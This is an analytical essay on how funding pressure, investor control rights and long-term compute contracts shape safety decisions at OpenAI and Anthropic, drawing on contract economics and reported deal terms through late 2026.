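A developer that spends faster than it planned has less time to raise money and is worse off if talks with a funder fail. The funder can then ask for a larger stake in the company or a say in its decisions.

### How long OpenAI's cash would have lasted

OpenAI ended 2025 with roughly $40 billion in cash, according to The Decoder. At a constant rate of burn, a company's runway in months is

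*runway = 12 × cash ÷ yearly burn*

The table shows how long the $40 billion would have lasted from the start of 2026 if OpenAI had raised nothing more.

| Burn assumed | Runway | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| $25bn a year | 19 months | August 2027 |
| $25bn in 2026, then $57bn in 2027 | 15 months | April 2027 |
| $45bn a year | under 11 months | November 2026 |

The first two rows use OpenAI's forecast from early 2026. The company expected its burn to more than double in 2027, so holding burn at $25 billion overstates its runway by about four months. The last row uses the $45 billion that The Information reported in December.

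OpenAI raised more money and held over $100 billion at the end of September 2026. If it burns about $14 billion in the last quarter, it will start 2027 with at least $86 billion. That would last more than two years if it burned the $40 billion a year it now forecasts, but only about a year if it spent as planned and its 2027 revenue matched the early 2026 forecast.

A company can also extend its runway by doing less. OpenAI budgeted $32 billion for training models in 2026, more than the $25 billion it then expected to burn, so on paper it could have stopped needing funders by halting all training. But it would have fallen behind its rivals, and it might have had to pay for the computing capacity anyway. In a negotiation, how bad it would be to cut back matters more than the exact date when the money runs out.

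### How a weaker fallback lowers the company's share

A party's fallback is what it would have if the negotiators reached no deal. Neither side will accept less than its fallback, so they are really bargaining over the surplus, which is the value the deal creates beyond the two fallbacks. In a simple version of the model that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, each side gets its own fallback plus half the surplus:

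*company's share = company's fallback + ½ × (total value − company's fallback − funder's fallback)*

Suppose a deal would create 100 to divide, the funder's fallback is zero, and the two sides split equally any surplus over their combined fallbacks. A company with a long runway might have a fallback of 40. The surplus is then 60, so the company gets 40 + 30 = 70 and the funder gets 30. If the company overspends and its fallback drops to 10, the surplus rises to 90, so the company gets 10 + 45 = 55 and the funder gets 45. The funder's share has risen by half, although the deal is worth no more and the funder contributes nothing extra.

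The equal split is an assumption. A company that needs money within weeks may have to settle for less than half the surplus because it can't wait for a better offer. If it gets a third, it receives 40 instead of 60 in the same example.

OpenAI's fallback includes its other ways of raising money, some of which looked worse by December 2026. Dina reports that the company had delayed its stock market listing. Two investors told the Financial Times that, unless sentiment about AI improved quickly, OpenAI might have to list below the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking in its private funding round. Still, OpenAI has more than $100 billion in the bank, so it can afford to refuse a bad offer for now.

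### Paying in control instead of price

The company in the example has to give up 15, and it could do so by selling its shares at a lower price. But a low share price can cost the founders more than the discount itself. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 young companies. Almost 95% of the investments included anti-dilution protection, which compensates earlier investors if the company later sells shares for less than they paid. In the strictest version, an investor who bought 100,000 shares at $10 would get another 100,000 free if the company next sold shares at $5. Most contracts used a milder formula, but either way the founders' stake shrinks further.

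Founders may therefore prefer to keep the share price up and offer funders control rights, which are powers to decide, block or reverse what the company does, such as a board seat or a veto over large purchases. Because the headline valuation doesn't fall, outsiders may not notice that the company had a weak bargaining position.

Founders could give up a safety pledge in such a trade, but a weak bargaining position doesn't by itself make that sensible. Suppose a pledge to test models for longer costs the company 5 in profit, and the founders value keeping it at 8. They would do better to give the funder additional shares worth 5 than to drop the pledge. The shortfall would then make them poorer but leave the pledge unchanged. They would drop it if they valued it at less than 5, or if they couldn't afford to give up any more shares. They might also have no choice if the funder already had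 the right to decide.

### Why control is hard to buy back

A funding contract can't specify what the company should do in every future situation. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, gives the example of a 1980 deal between a computer maker and a software producer, which could hardly have included a clause about the internet. But the parties can agree beforehand on who will decide. Economists call the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open "residual control". Hart argues in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that, as with other goods, some ways of allocating it are better than others.

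Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton (1992) modelled how an investor and a founder with no money should allocate control. The investor cares only about profit. The founder also gets a private benefit from the project, such as satisfaction or reputation, which the investor can't share.

Hart illustrates the conflict with a project owned 10% by its founder and 90% by an investor. Continuing the project would give the founder a private benefit worth $100. If stopping it would save $200, stopping is better overall, but a founder in control would continue, because stopping would bring the founder only $20 and end the $100 benefit. An investor in control would stop. If stopping would save only $80, continuing is better overall, but an investor in control would still stop to gain 90% of the savings, or $72.

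The two sides could try to bargain to avoid a bad decision. When the founder has control and stopping would save $200, the investor can offer the founder between $80 and $180 to stop, and both will gain. When the investor has control and stopping would save $80, the founder would have to pay at least $72 to keep the project going. Continuing is worth $92 to the founder, so they would gladly pay. But a founder with that much money might not have needed an investor, so a poor founder can give up control much more easily than buy it back.

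Aghion and Bolton conclude that the founder should keep control if the project will always earn enough to repay the investor. If it might not, the investor should have control in just enough situations to expect to break even, starting with those where pursuing profit reduces the founder's private benefit least. Ordinary debt works roughly like this, because lenders can seize assets only if the borrower fails to pay. A later comment, also titled *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that the main result holds only under an additional condition.

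In theory, a contract could give investors control when a company does well rather than badly, since a very successful company might outgrow its founder. Hart suggests that contracts rarely work that way because founders would have little reason to work hard if success meant losing control of their company.

The model can treat a founder's wish to delay a dangerous product as a private benefit. An investor in control will release the product on time even if the delay is worth $100 to the founder and costs only $80 in profit. But if the founder enjoys the prestige of being first, an investor worried about lawsuits could make the company more cautious. The model counts only the gains of the founder and the investor, so a contract that suits them both can still be bad for everyone else.

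### Money in stages

Venture investors usually fund a year or two of a company's work and then decide whether to continue. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers 1995) examined 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors monitored companies more often in industries with heavy research spending and few physical assets. A failed company in such an industry leaves little for investors to sell, so they depend more on being able to stop funding it. Kaplan and Stromberg did not find the same industry pattern, but their sample was smaller.

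Each new stage also brings a new negotiation, in which the company's bargaining power depends on its alternatives at the time. A company that raises three years of money at once negotiates only once, perhaps after a good year, but if it raises the same amount in yearly stages, a bad year will probably affect at least one of the three deals. *Team Production in Venture Capital Investing* points out that founders risk having their stake shrink substantially in later rounds, as well as investors refusing to fund the company further.

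Investors can also divide a single round into stages by promising a sum and releasing part of it only when the company meets a target. About 15% of the investments in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample worked this way. In first rounds, investors had a guaranteed voting majority in 65% of the deals with staged payments, compared with 28% of the others. Investors therefore often combined staging with voting control rather than choosing between them.

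### What venture contracts say about control

When they invested, the venture capitalists in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample held a majority of board seats in 25% of cases and the founders in 14%. In the other 61% neither side had a majority, which usually left the deciding votes to directors whom both sides had approved. If the company did badly, investors had a board majority in 36% of cases. Investors also had a majority of shareholder votes in 53% of cases, and in 69% if the managers missed their targets or left before they had earned their shares.

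The contracts stated exactly what would trigger such a change. One gave the investors voting control if operating profit fell below an agreed level. Another gave them three more board seats if the company's net worth fell too low, and a third gave them a board majority if the company failed to hire a chief executive within nine months.

Investors also gained control as companies came back for more money. The table shows how often each side had a majority that did not depend on the company's performance.

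| Funding round | Investors, votes | Founders, votes | Investors, board |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41% | 21% | 12% |
| Second | 61% | 8% | 27% |
| Third | 61% | 3% | 34% |
| Fourth or later | 71% | 0% | 55% |

The rows cover different sets of companies, so some of the change could come from which companies needed a fourth round. But when Kaplan and Stromberg compared consecutive rounds of the same company, the founders' share of the equity fell by an average of 10 percentage points per round. Other evidence is less clear. Hart, citing an earlier version of the study, reported that investors had less control in late rounds, the reverse of the published result. *Evolution of Decision and Control Rights in Venture Capital Contracts*, which covers 290 German contracts and 464 investment rounds, found that investors' share of control rights neither rose nor fell steadily over the relationship.

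Founders can't fully rely on the terms they first agreed to. In about 30% of later financing rounds, the parties renegotiated some right from an earlier contract. Most often they raised the share price at which investors would have to give up their special rights, or changed what investors would receive if the company closed.

A company that does well can usually escape the controls it accepted when it was weak. In 95% of rounds, the investors' special rights ended automatically if the company listed on a stock exchange on good enough terms, typically at three times the price the investors had paid.

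These contracts date from 1986 to 1999, and the median round was $4.5 million. OpenAI's $20 billion round is more than 4,000 times as large. The study is good evidence that investors take control rights as well as shares, and take more when a company struggles. It can't show how often they would use those rights against a safety pledge, because it did not cover such pledges.

### Why safety pledges are exposed

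Contracts work best when both sides can measure what was promised. The venture contracts tied money and votes to revenue, profit, patents and the hiring of executives. A promise to release a model only with "adequate safeguards" is much harder to write into a contract, because the parties could disagree about what is adequate and a court would struggle to settle the dispute.

A developer whose next payment depends on revenue or a release date, but not on safety, has an incentive to hurry its safety tests. Economists have shown that when an employer rewards only the tasks it can measure, workers neglect the rest. The problem is smaller where an outside body can judge the result. Some of the contracts in the sample released shares to employees when the US Food and Drug Administration approved a new drug. A safety requirement can also become a financial target if an independent body certifies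 that it has been met.

Most of the benefit of AI safety also goes to people outside the company. Suppose a three-month delay costs a developer $1 billion in profit and prevents $3 billion of expected harm, of which only $500 million would have fallen on the developer. The delay is worthwhile for society but leaves the developer $500 million worse off. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) similarly argues that developers underinvest in safety research because they pay high upfront costs and rivals share in the results. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and recommends compulsory insurance, but this argument doesn't depend on that remedy.

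A developer that is short of money has even less incentive to prevent accidents. A company can't pay more in damages than it has, so a developer with $10 billion of assets loses no more from causing $200 billion of harm than from causing $10 billion. Trout also lists financial distress among the conditions that can distort how much care a company takes. Managers who expect to run out of cash next year have little reason to prevent an accident that might happen in five years.

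An investor who looks only at the company's accounts will see testing and delay as costs, but investors who own shares in several developers have reason to consider the whole industry. A serious accident at one developer would damage the whole industry's reputation, and these investors would bear more of that loss than the company that caused it. According to Dina, at least one investor holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Such an investor might sensibly want both companies to be more careful than either would choose to be alone.

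Softening a pledge also costs less than breaking a supply contract, because the company owes nobody compensation.

### What strengthens the company's side

If a second funder offers the company in the earlier example a deal worth 40, the company's fallback returns to 40 and its share to 70, however little cash it has left. Anthropic was in a similarly strong position in 2025, when investors gave it far more than it had first sought. But very few funders can invest $20 billion, and they read the same news about the industry, so they may all lose interest just when a company most needs a rival offer.

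Founders whom investors can't easily replace also get better terms. In Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, investors were about 20 percentage points less likely to have voting control if the founders had previously built a company that went public or was bought by a public company. Investors try to limit this advantage by discouraging founders from leaving. About 41% of the investments required founders to earn their shares over time, and roughly 70% temporarily barred them from working for a competitor. Well-known AI researchers probably have more leverage than most founders. Ilya Sutskever, for example, raised $1 billion for a new company with no product. That leverage protects a safety pledge only if the researchers want to honor the pledge.

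A funder that has already invested heavily in a developer may have to keep paying. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for the position of state-owned companies in socialist economies, which could overspend because they expected the government to rescue them. Private funders can end up as rescuers too. Suppose a funder has put $50 billion into a developer that now needs another $20 billion to survive. The funder's whole stake will be worth $30 billion if it pays and $5 billion if it refuses. Paying would bring its total investment to $70 billion, far more than the stake would be worth. But the first $50 billion is gone either way, and paying leaves the funder with $10 billion after the new outlay, which is $5 billion more than it would have if it refused.

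In the bargaining model, such a funder has a negative fallback. If it would lose 20 without a deal and the company's fallback is 10, the surplus rises from 90 to 110 and the company's share from 55 to 65, so the company recovers two thirds of what it lost by overspending. Paying in stages limits this problem at first because the funder has less to lose, but the total at risk grows with each stage.

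A funder that needs the company to survive can still attach conditions to its money. Eurotunnel's banks had little choice but to keep lending, yet they ended up with a large part of the company. The prospect of rescue does not necessarily favour safety either. It reduces the pressure on a developer to give up its pledges, but it also gives the developer less reason to avoid losses, because it expects somebody else to cover them. Trout calls the second effect "charity hazard" when the expected rescuer is a government.

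## What funders obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI first took money from investors in 2019, on terms that limited their profits and gave them almost no say in its decisions. By the end of 2025 it had removed the profit limits, and it could no longer decide alone whether it had built AGI. Few of the terms funders obtained mention safety, but several changed who would make decisions about it.

### The capped-profit company

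In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company and put its nonprofit's board in charge. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it would need to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Investors' returns were capped, and the nonprofit would receive everything above the cap. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in.

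OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. Altman said in 2021 that they had fallen to single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years, so a patient investor might never reach it.

The caps concerned only money, but other rules kept investors out of decisions about safety. Every investor signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could own a share of the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

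OpenAI had some room to insist on these terms because Altman estimated it had enough cash for about two years. It also chose sympathetic investors, such as Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation.

### Microsoft's investments from 2019 to 2023

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI said at the time that selling a product would have meant "changing our focus", so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI built AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. In principle, the nonprofit's board could therefore withhold OpenAI's most powerful, and perhaps most dangerous, system from the company's largest funder.

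Microsoft also needed the deal. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told his superiors in a June 2019 email that he was "very, very worried" about how far the company was behind Google. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

Microsoft invested about $2 billion more in 2021. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, it agreed to invest a reported $10 billion, largely to pay for OpenAI's computing on Microsoft's cloud. According to press reports at the time, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its money, and then 49% up to a cap. OpenAI also paid Microsoft a fifth of its revenue. These terms were purely financial, and Microsoft still had no seat on the board.

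The 2023 agreement also gave AGI a financial definition. According to documents obtained by The Information and quoted by Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system could outperform people at most work and still not meet this definition. The definition made it harder for the board to end Microsoft's rights, because Microsoft would keep them until OpenAI's technology could generate enough profit to pay it in full.

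Microsoft's access to the models directly affected at least one safety decision. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major releases. In 2024 a former OpenAI employee told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft denied this at first, then confirmed that the test had gone ahead before the review. The test reached few users, but it shows that a funder with its own copy of a model can deploy it before the developer's safety process is complete.

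### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors supported the decision: Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Microsoft had no vote and heard about it only minutes before the public.

Neither Microsoft nor the staff could overturn the board's decision, but they could leave the board in charge of a company with few staff and much less funding. Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, much of it as credit for cloud computing. Microsoft could keep using the existing models under its licence, and on 20 November its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of about 770 OpenAI employees signed a letter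 threatening to join them there unless the board resigned.

The employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Many may have signed out of loyalty or because their colleagues had, and the letter can't show how much each motive mattered.

The previous section's bargaining model fits this episode well. Without a deal, the board would have had an unhappy main funder and a company with hardly any staff, while Microsoft would have had the staff and a licence to the technology. Altman returned within five days. Of the directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July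 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

The participants disagree about why the board acted. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said Altman had withheld information for years and had given the board inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's safety processes. She said the directors had learned on Twitter about ChatGPT's release. Sutskever testified in 2025, for Musk's lawsuit, that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer.

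The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. According to the summary, the firm found that trust had broken down and that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that his conduct had not required his removal.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A board can dismiss an executive for dishonesty without objecting to any particular product, even if some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety procedures. None of the accounts describes Microsoft demanding a release that the board had blocked, and there is no sign that OpenAI was running out of cash. The episode changed who made safety decisions and showed later directors that their formal control might not survive a dispute with the staff and the main funder.

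### The October 2024 round

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion in a round led by Thrive Capital. OpenAI said it would use the money for research and more computing capacity. Reuters and other outlets reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert into a more conventional for-profit company within two years.

That term was nominally about money, but it put pressure on the nonprofit's control. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, run and control its operations, while the nonprofit would hold shares and concentrate on charity. If that plan had gone through, the directors with the final say over safety would have answered to shareholders.

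Reuters reported that OpenAI also made an unusual request in return, asking the investors not to fund rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. A company with few offers would be unlikely to ask for that, so OpenAI probably didn't promise to restructure out of a desperate need for money. Investors may instead have refused to pay such a high price for shares with capped returns.

### SoftBank's condition

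The Japanese investment company SoftBank set an earlier deadline in March 2025, when it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI to pay for computing power. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set out a first payment of $10 billion in April. In December, OpenAI would receive up to $30 billion more if it completed a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, and only $10 billion more if it did not. Certain circumstances could extend the deadline into early 2026.

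The difference between the two December payments was $20 billion, although *OpenAI has an AGI problem* puts the potential loss at up to $10 billion. The lower figure may count only SoftBank's own money, because other investors were to provide up to $10 billion of the total. Either amount was large for a company that expected to burn about $9 billion in cash that year. But Smith reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in November 2025 that the company could break even if it wanted to. OpenAI needed the money to expand as planned, but could have survived for some time without it.

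A company's "waterfall" is the set of rules for who receives its profits, in what order and up to what limit. SoftBank's published condition therefore concerned money and did not require the nonprofit to give up control. This mattered in May 2025, when OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Creative Collaboration's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (2025) attributes that decision to pressure from regulators and critics.

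SoftBank wanted uncapped profits but was willing to leave the nonprofit formally in charge. It completed its part of the second payment, $22.5 billion, on 26 December, which brought its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

### The October 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure and had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. State attorneys general oversee charities and can sue to stop them from misusing their assets. SoftBank's deadline gave all three more bargaining power, because a long delay would have cost OpenAI billions of dollars. OpenAI reached agreement with them in October 2025.

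The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In exchange, it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. That claim would have been worth little if OpenAI had done only fairly well, and an enormous amount if it had become one of the most profitable companies in history. The foundation also kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

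Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, worth $135 billion. It had held 32.5% before recent funding rounds diluted its stake. The table gives the main terms of the new agreement, as announced by OpenAI (2025).

| Term | Who gained | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Shares without a cap on returns | Microsoft | Money |
| OpenAI to buy a further $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services | Microsoft | Money |
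| Independent panel must verify any declaration of AGI | Microsoft | Who decides |
| Licence to models through 2032, including those built after AGI | Microsoft | Who decides how to use them |
| Freedom to develop AGI alone or with other companies | Microsoft | Who decides |
| Microsoft loses its right of first refusal to supply compute | OpenAI | Money |
| Some products can run on any company's cloud | OpenAI | Money |
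| OpenAI can develop some products with other companies | OpenAI | Money |
| OpenAI can release some open-weight models | OpenAI | A safety decision |

The panel took away the power to declare AGI alone, which OpenAI had held for six years. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft had worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early in order to escape the partnership. An outside panel could prevent that abuse, but it also prevented the nonprofit from acting alone if it sincerely thought a system was too powerful to share. The licence to models built after AGI requires "appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement doesn't define.

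The term that lets OpenAI release open-weight models bears most directly on safety, because anyone can download and modify such a model and the developer can't recall it. OpenAI won this term from Microsoft, its funder, which gave up a restriction on a risky step. The term covers only models that meet certain capability criteria, which are also undefined.

The attorneys general obtained the most explicit safety terms. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair can't serve on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance, and it promised to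 stay in California.

These conditions changed who makes decisions, and they could directly stop a release. Their main weakness at the start was that every director of the foundation except the committee's chair also sat on the corporation's board. Any objection from the foundation would therefore have had to come largely from people who also ran the company.

### How the $122 billion arrived

OpenAI announced its largest funding round in February 2026 and completed it on 31 March. The round totalled $122 billion and valued the company at $852 billion. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to provide $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, to help pay for chips, data centres and staff. Most of the money was due later.

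The table divides the total using Bloomberg's amounts and the payment dates in Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026). It assumes that the smaller investors, including individuals who put in $3 billion, paid at the start. Figures are in billions of dollars.

| Investor | Due around the start | Due in July and October | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 15 | – | 35 |
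| Nvidia | 10 | 20 | – |
| SoftBank | 10 | 20 | – |
| Others | 12 | – | – |
| Total | 47 | 40 | 35 |

Reports that some of the money was staged or conditional were therefore correct, and OpenAI could count on at most 39% of it immediately. The payments from Nvidia and SoftBank depended mainly on set dates, and OpenAI did not have to reach a revenue target or release a model to receive them. They also depended on the funders' finances. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) discloses that the company borrowed its entire July payment.

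Amazon's conditions are harder to assess. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, says that either of two events would oblige the company to pay the $35 billion: a stock market listing by OpenAI, or "specified milestones". The published contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), redacts the milestones and the events that could suspend the obligation. Bloomberg describes the milestone as technological. If that is right, OpenAI had a $35 billion incentive to reach it quickly, and a pause for safety would have delayed the money.

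The incentive did not last long. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion by the end of July, although OpenAI had not listed its shares.

Amazon may have made these payments without OpenAI reaching a milestone, because the contract also let Amazon buy the shares at any time at the February price. By September investors were offering to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, about 40% above its March valuation, so Amazon may have wanted to own the shares sooner.

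The round's published terms concern only money and business. The contract gives Amazon no board seat and no veto over research or releases, but it mentions a separate investment letter and an investors' rights agreement, which may give Amazon other powers. Amazon is also a supplier to OpenAI, and its obligation to invest would have ended if the two companies had ended their collaboration on cloud services. A commercial dispute could therefore have cost OpenAI up to $35 billion in funding.

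### What OpenAI won from Microsoft in 2026

Amazon's investment also improved OpenAI's position against Microsoft. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm, notes that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now sell all its products through any cloud provider and that Microsoft's licence, which still runs through 2032, was no longer exclusive.

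OpenAI also won a limit on what it pays Microsoft. It still owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, but only through 2030 and up to an undisclosed total. That share would be about $7 billion on the $35 billion of revenue OpenAI expects for 2026. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue.

OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison interprets as the end of the AGI clause. Under the new terms, building AGI would not stop these payments or end Microsoft's licence early. Two months earlier, the companies had said that their definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged.

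The nonprofit thus lost what remained of its contractual power to withhold AGI from Microsoft. The loss was smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI had never used the clause, the reported $100 billion test had little to do with danger, and the 2025 agreement had already extended Microsoft's licence past AGI. The clause had also given OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early. A shortage of money is unlikely to explain why the clause ended, since OpenAI had just raised $122 billion and won most of the other changes.

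### The attempt to raise $20 billion

OpenAI's bargaining position weakened in the autumn of 2026. In September it wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion in a private round, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI also moved its stock market listing to the first half of 2027.

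It is unclear how much of the $20 billion OpenAI has secured. Ehsan put the amount at $11 billion in early December, but CNBC had reported $15 billion three weeks earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The higher figure may include promises investors had not yet signed.

Investors objected to more than the cash burn. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI told them its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had reported a month earlier. Some existing backers also questioned how OpenAI presented spending commitments that were not binding on customers or suppliers. Anthropic's share offering gave investors an alternative, and AI shares in general had fallen.

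So far, OpenAI's weaker position seems to have led mainly to a lower valuation and a smaller round. The new valuation is still nearly 50% above the one from March. Selling $20 billion of shares at $1.25 trillion gives the new investors about 1.6% of the company, compared with 1.3% at $1.5 trillion. The extra dilution for existing shareholders is very small, and no report describes the new investors asking for board seats, vetoes or changes to safety policy.

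The lower valuation could matter more if OpenAI lists below $1.25 trillion, and investors who fear that may ask for anti-dilution protection. Earlier investors bought at a valuation of $852 billion or less, so only a much larger fall would affect them.

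## How compute contracts raise the cost of stopping

A supplier with a long-term compute contract can influence a developer to keep releasing products without asking it to, whereas an investor needs a vote or a condition on its funding to insist on this. Once a developer has agreed to pay for years of computing capacity, it has to keep earning enough to cover the bill, which it still owes if it stops work. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 and amended in November, describes such contracts in unusual detail.

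Anthropic's suppliers have little formal power over the company. Those that own shares hold mostly non-voting ones. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon has agreed to own no more than 12% of the company and Google no more than 14.99%, though each can waive its cap. But *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) shows that the three big cloud companies are each an investor, a supplier, a sales channel and a competitor. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from what it buys, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

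### Contracts that Anthropic must pay regardless

A customer with a take-or-pay contract owes a minimum amount even if it uses less. The table combines terms from Zinner and from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
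| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | Mid-2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic buys only $80 billion of computing from Amazon by April 2036, it will owe roughly the remaining $30 billion of its minimum, subject to some adjustments. A short halt might cost nothing extra under this contract if Anthropic could make up the spending later, which depends on how often Amazon checks the minimum.

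Some of the power contracts last even longer. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that certain dedicated power and data centre arrangements have initial terms of 20 years and no cap on the fuel costs Anthropic must cover. Anthropic's chip leases from Broadcom run for five years, so one power contract could outlast several generations of chips.

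### Leases through separate financing companies

Anthropic's equipment leases from Broadcom total $161.2 billion. A separate company bought some of the chips Anthropic uses with money from lenders led by Apollo, and Anthropic's rent repays those lenders. Cape Fear Advisors found the details of that deal in the filings of four other companies. Similarly, a tenant's promise to pay rent for 20 years helps a data centre builder get a construction loan.

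These arrangements probably make it harder to negotiate a pause in payments. A cloud company with large profits can afford to wait for a customer's money, but a company that exists only to own chips needs the rent to pay its lenders. Those lenders therefore have a financial interest in Anthropic's continued sales, whatever they think of its safety policies.

### Money that returns to the supplier

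In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money that the customer then spends on the supplier's products. The clearest example is Broadcom's agreement to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of rent. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. Interest is 9% a year, or 13% during a "Breach Period" under the contract, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter.

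Google and Amazon have also offered more money, on different conditions. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but can defer some of that if Anthropic misses revenue targets. A halt that reduced sales could therefore also reduce funding. Anthropic had drawn none of the $20 billion by the end of June, and it has enough cash after its share offering that it doesn't need the money now.

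Amazon has offered Anthropic a further $15 billion, which becomes available in steps of $5 billion as the companies reach milestones for computing capacity. Zinner describes these as milestones for Anthropic to meet, while Cape Fear Advisors, reading Amazon's report, describes them as deliveries by Amazon. If Cape Fear Advisors is right, a pause in training wouldn't delay the money as long as Amazon kept delivering.

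Circular financing can make stopping more expensive because it lets a developer sign for more capacity than it could otherwise afford. It also gives the supplier more to lose if the developer fails.

### Why reported totals differ

News reports gave several totals for Anthropic's commitments within about two weeks.

| Total | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475bn | 26 October | Cloud computing purchases |
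| $542bn to $567bn | 26 October | $417bn of deals plus an estimate for later purchases of Google-designed chips |
| Up to $750bn | 26 October | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| About $800bn | 28 October | Compute deals added up by supplier |
| $895.4bn | 2 November | Purchases and leases in the first amendment |
| $900.9bn | 10 November | Purchases and leases in a later amendment |

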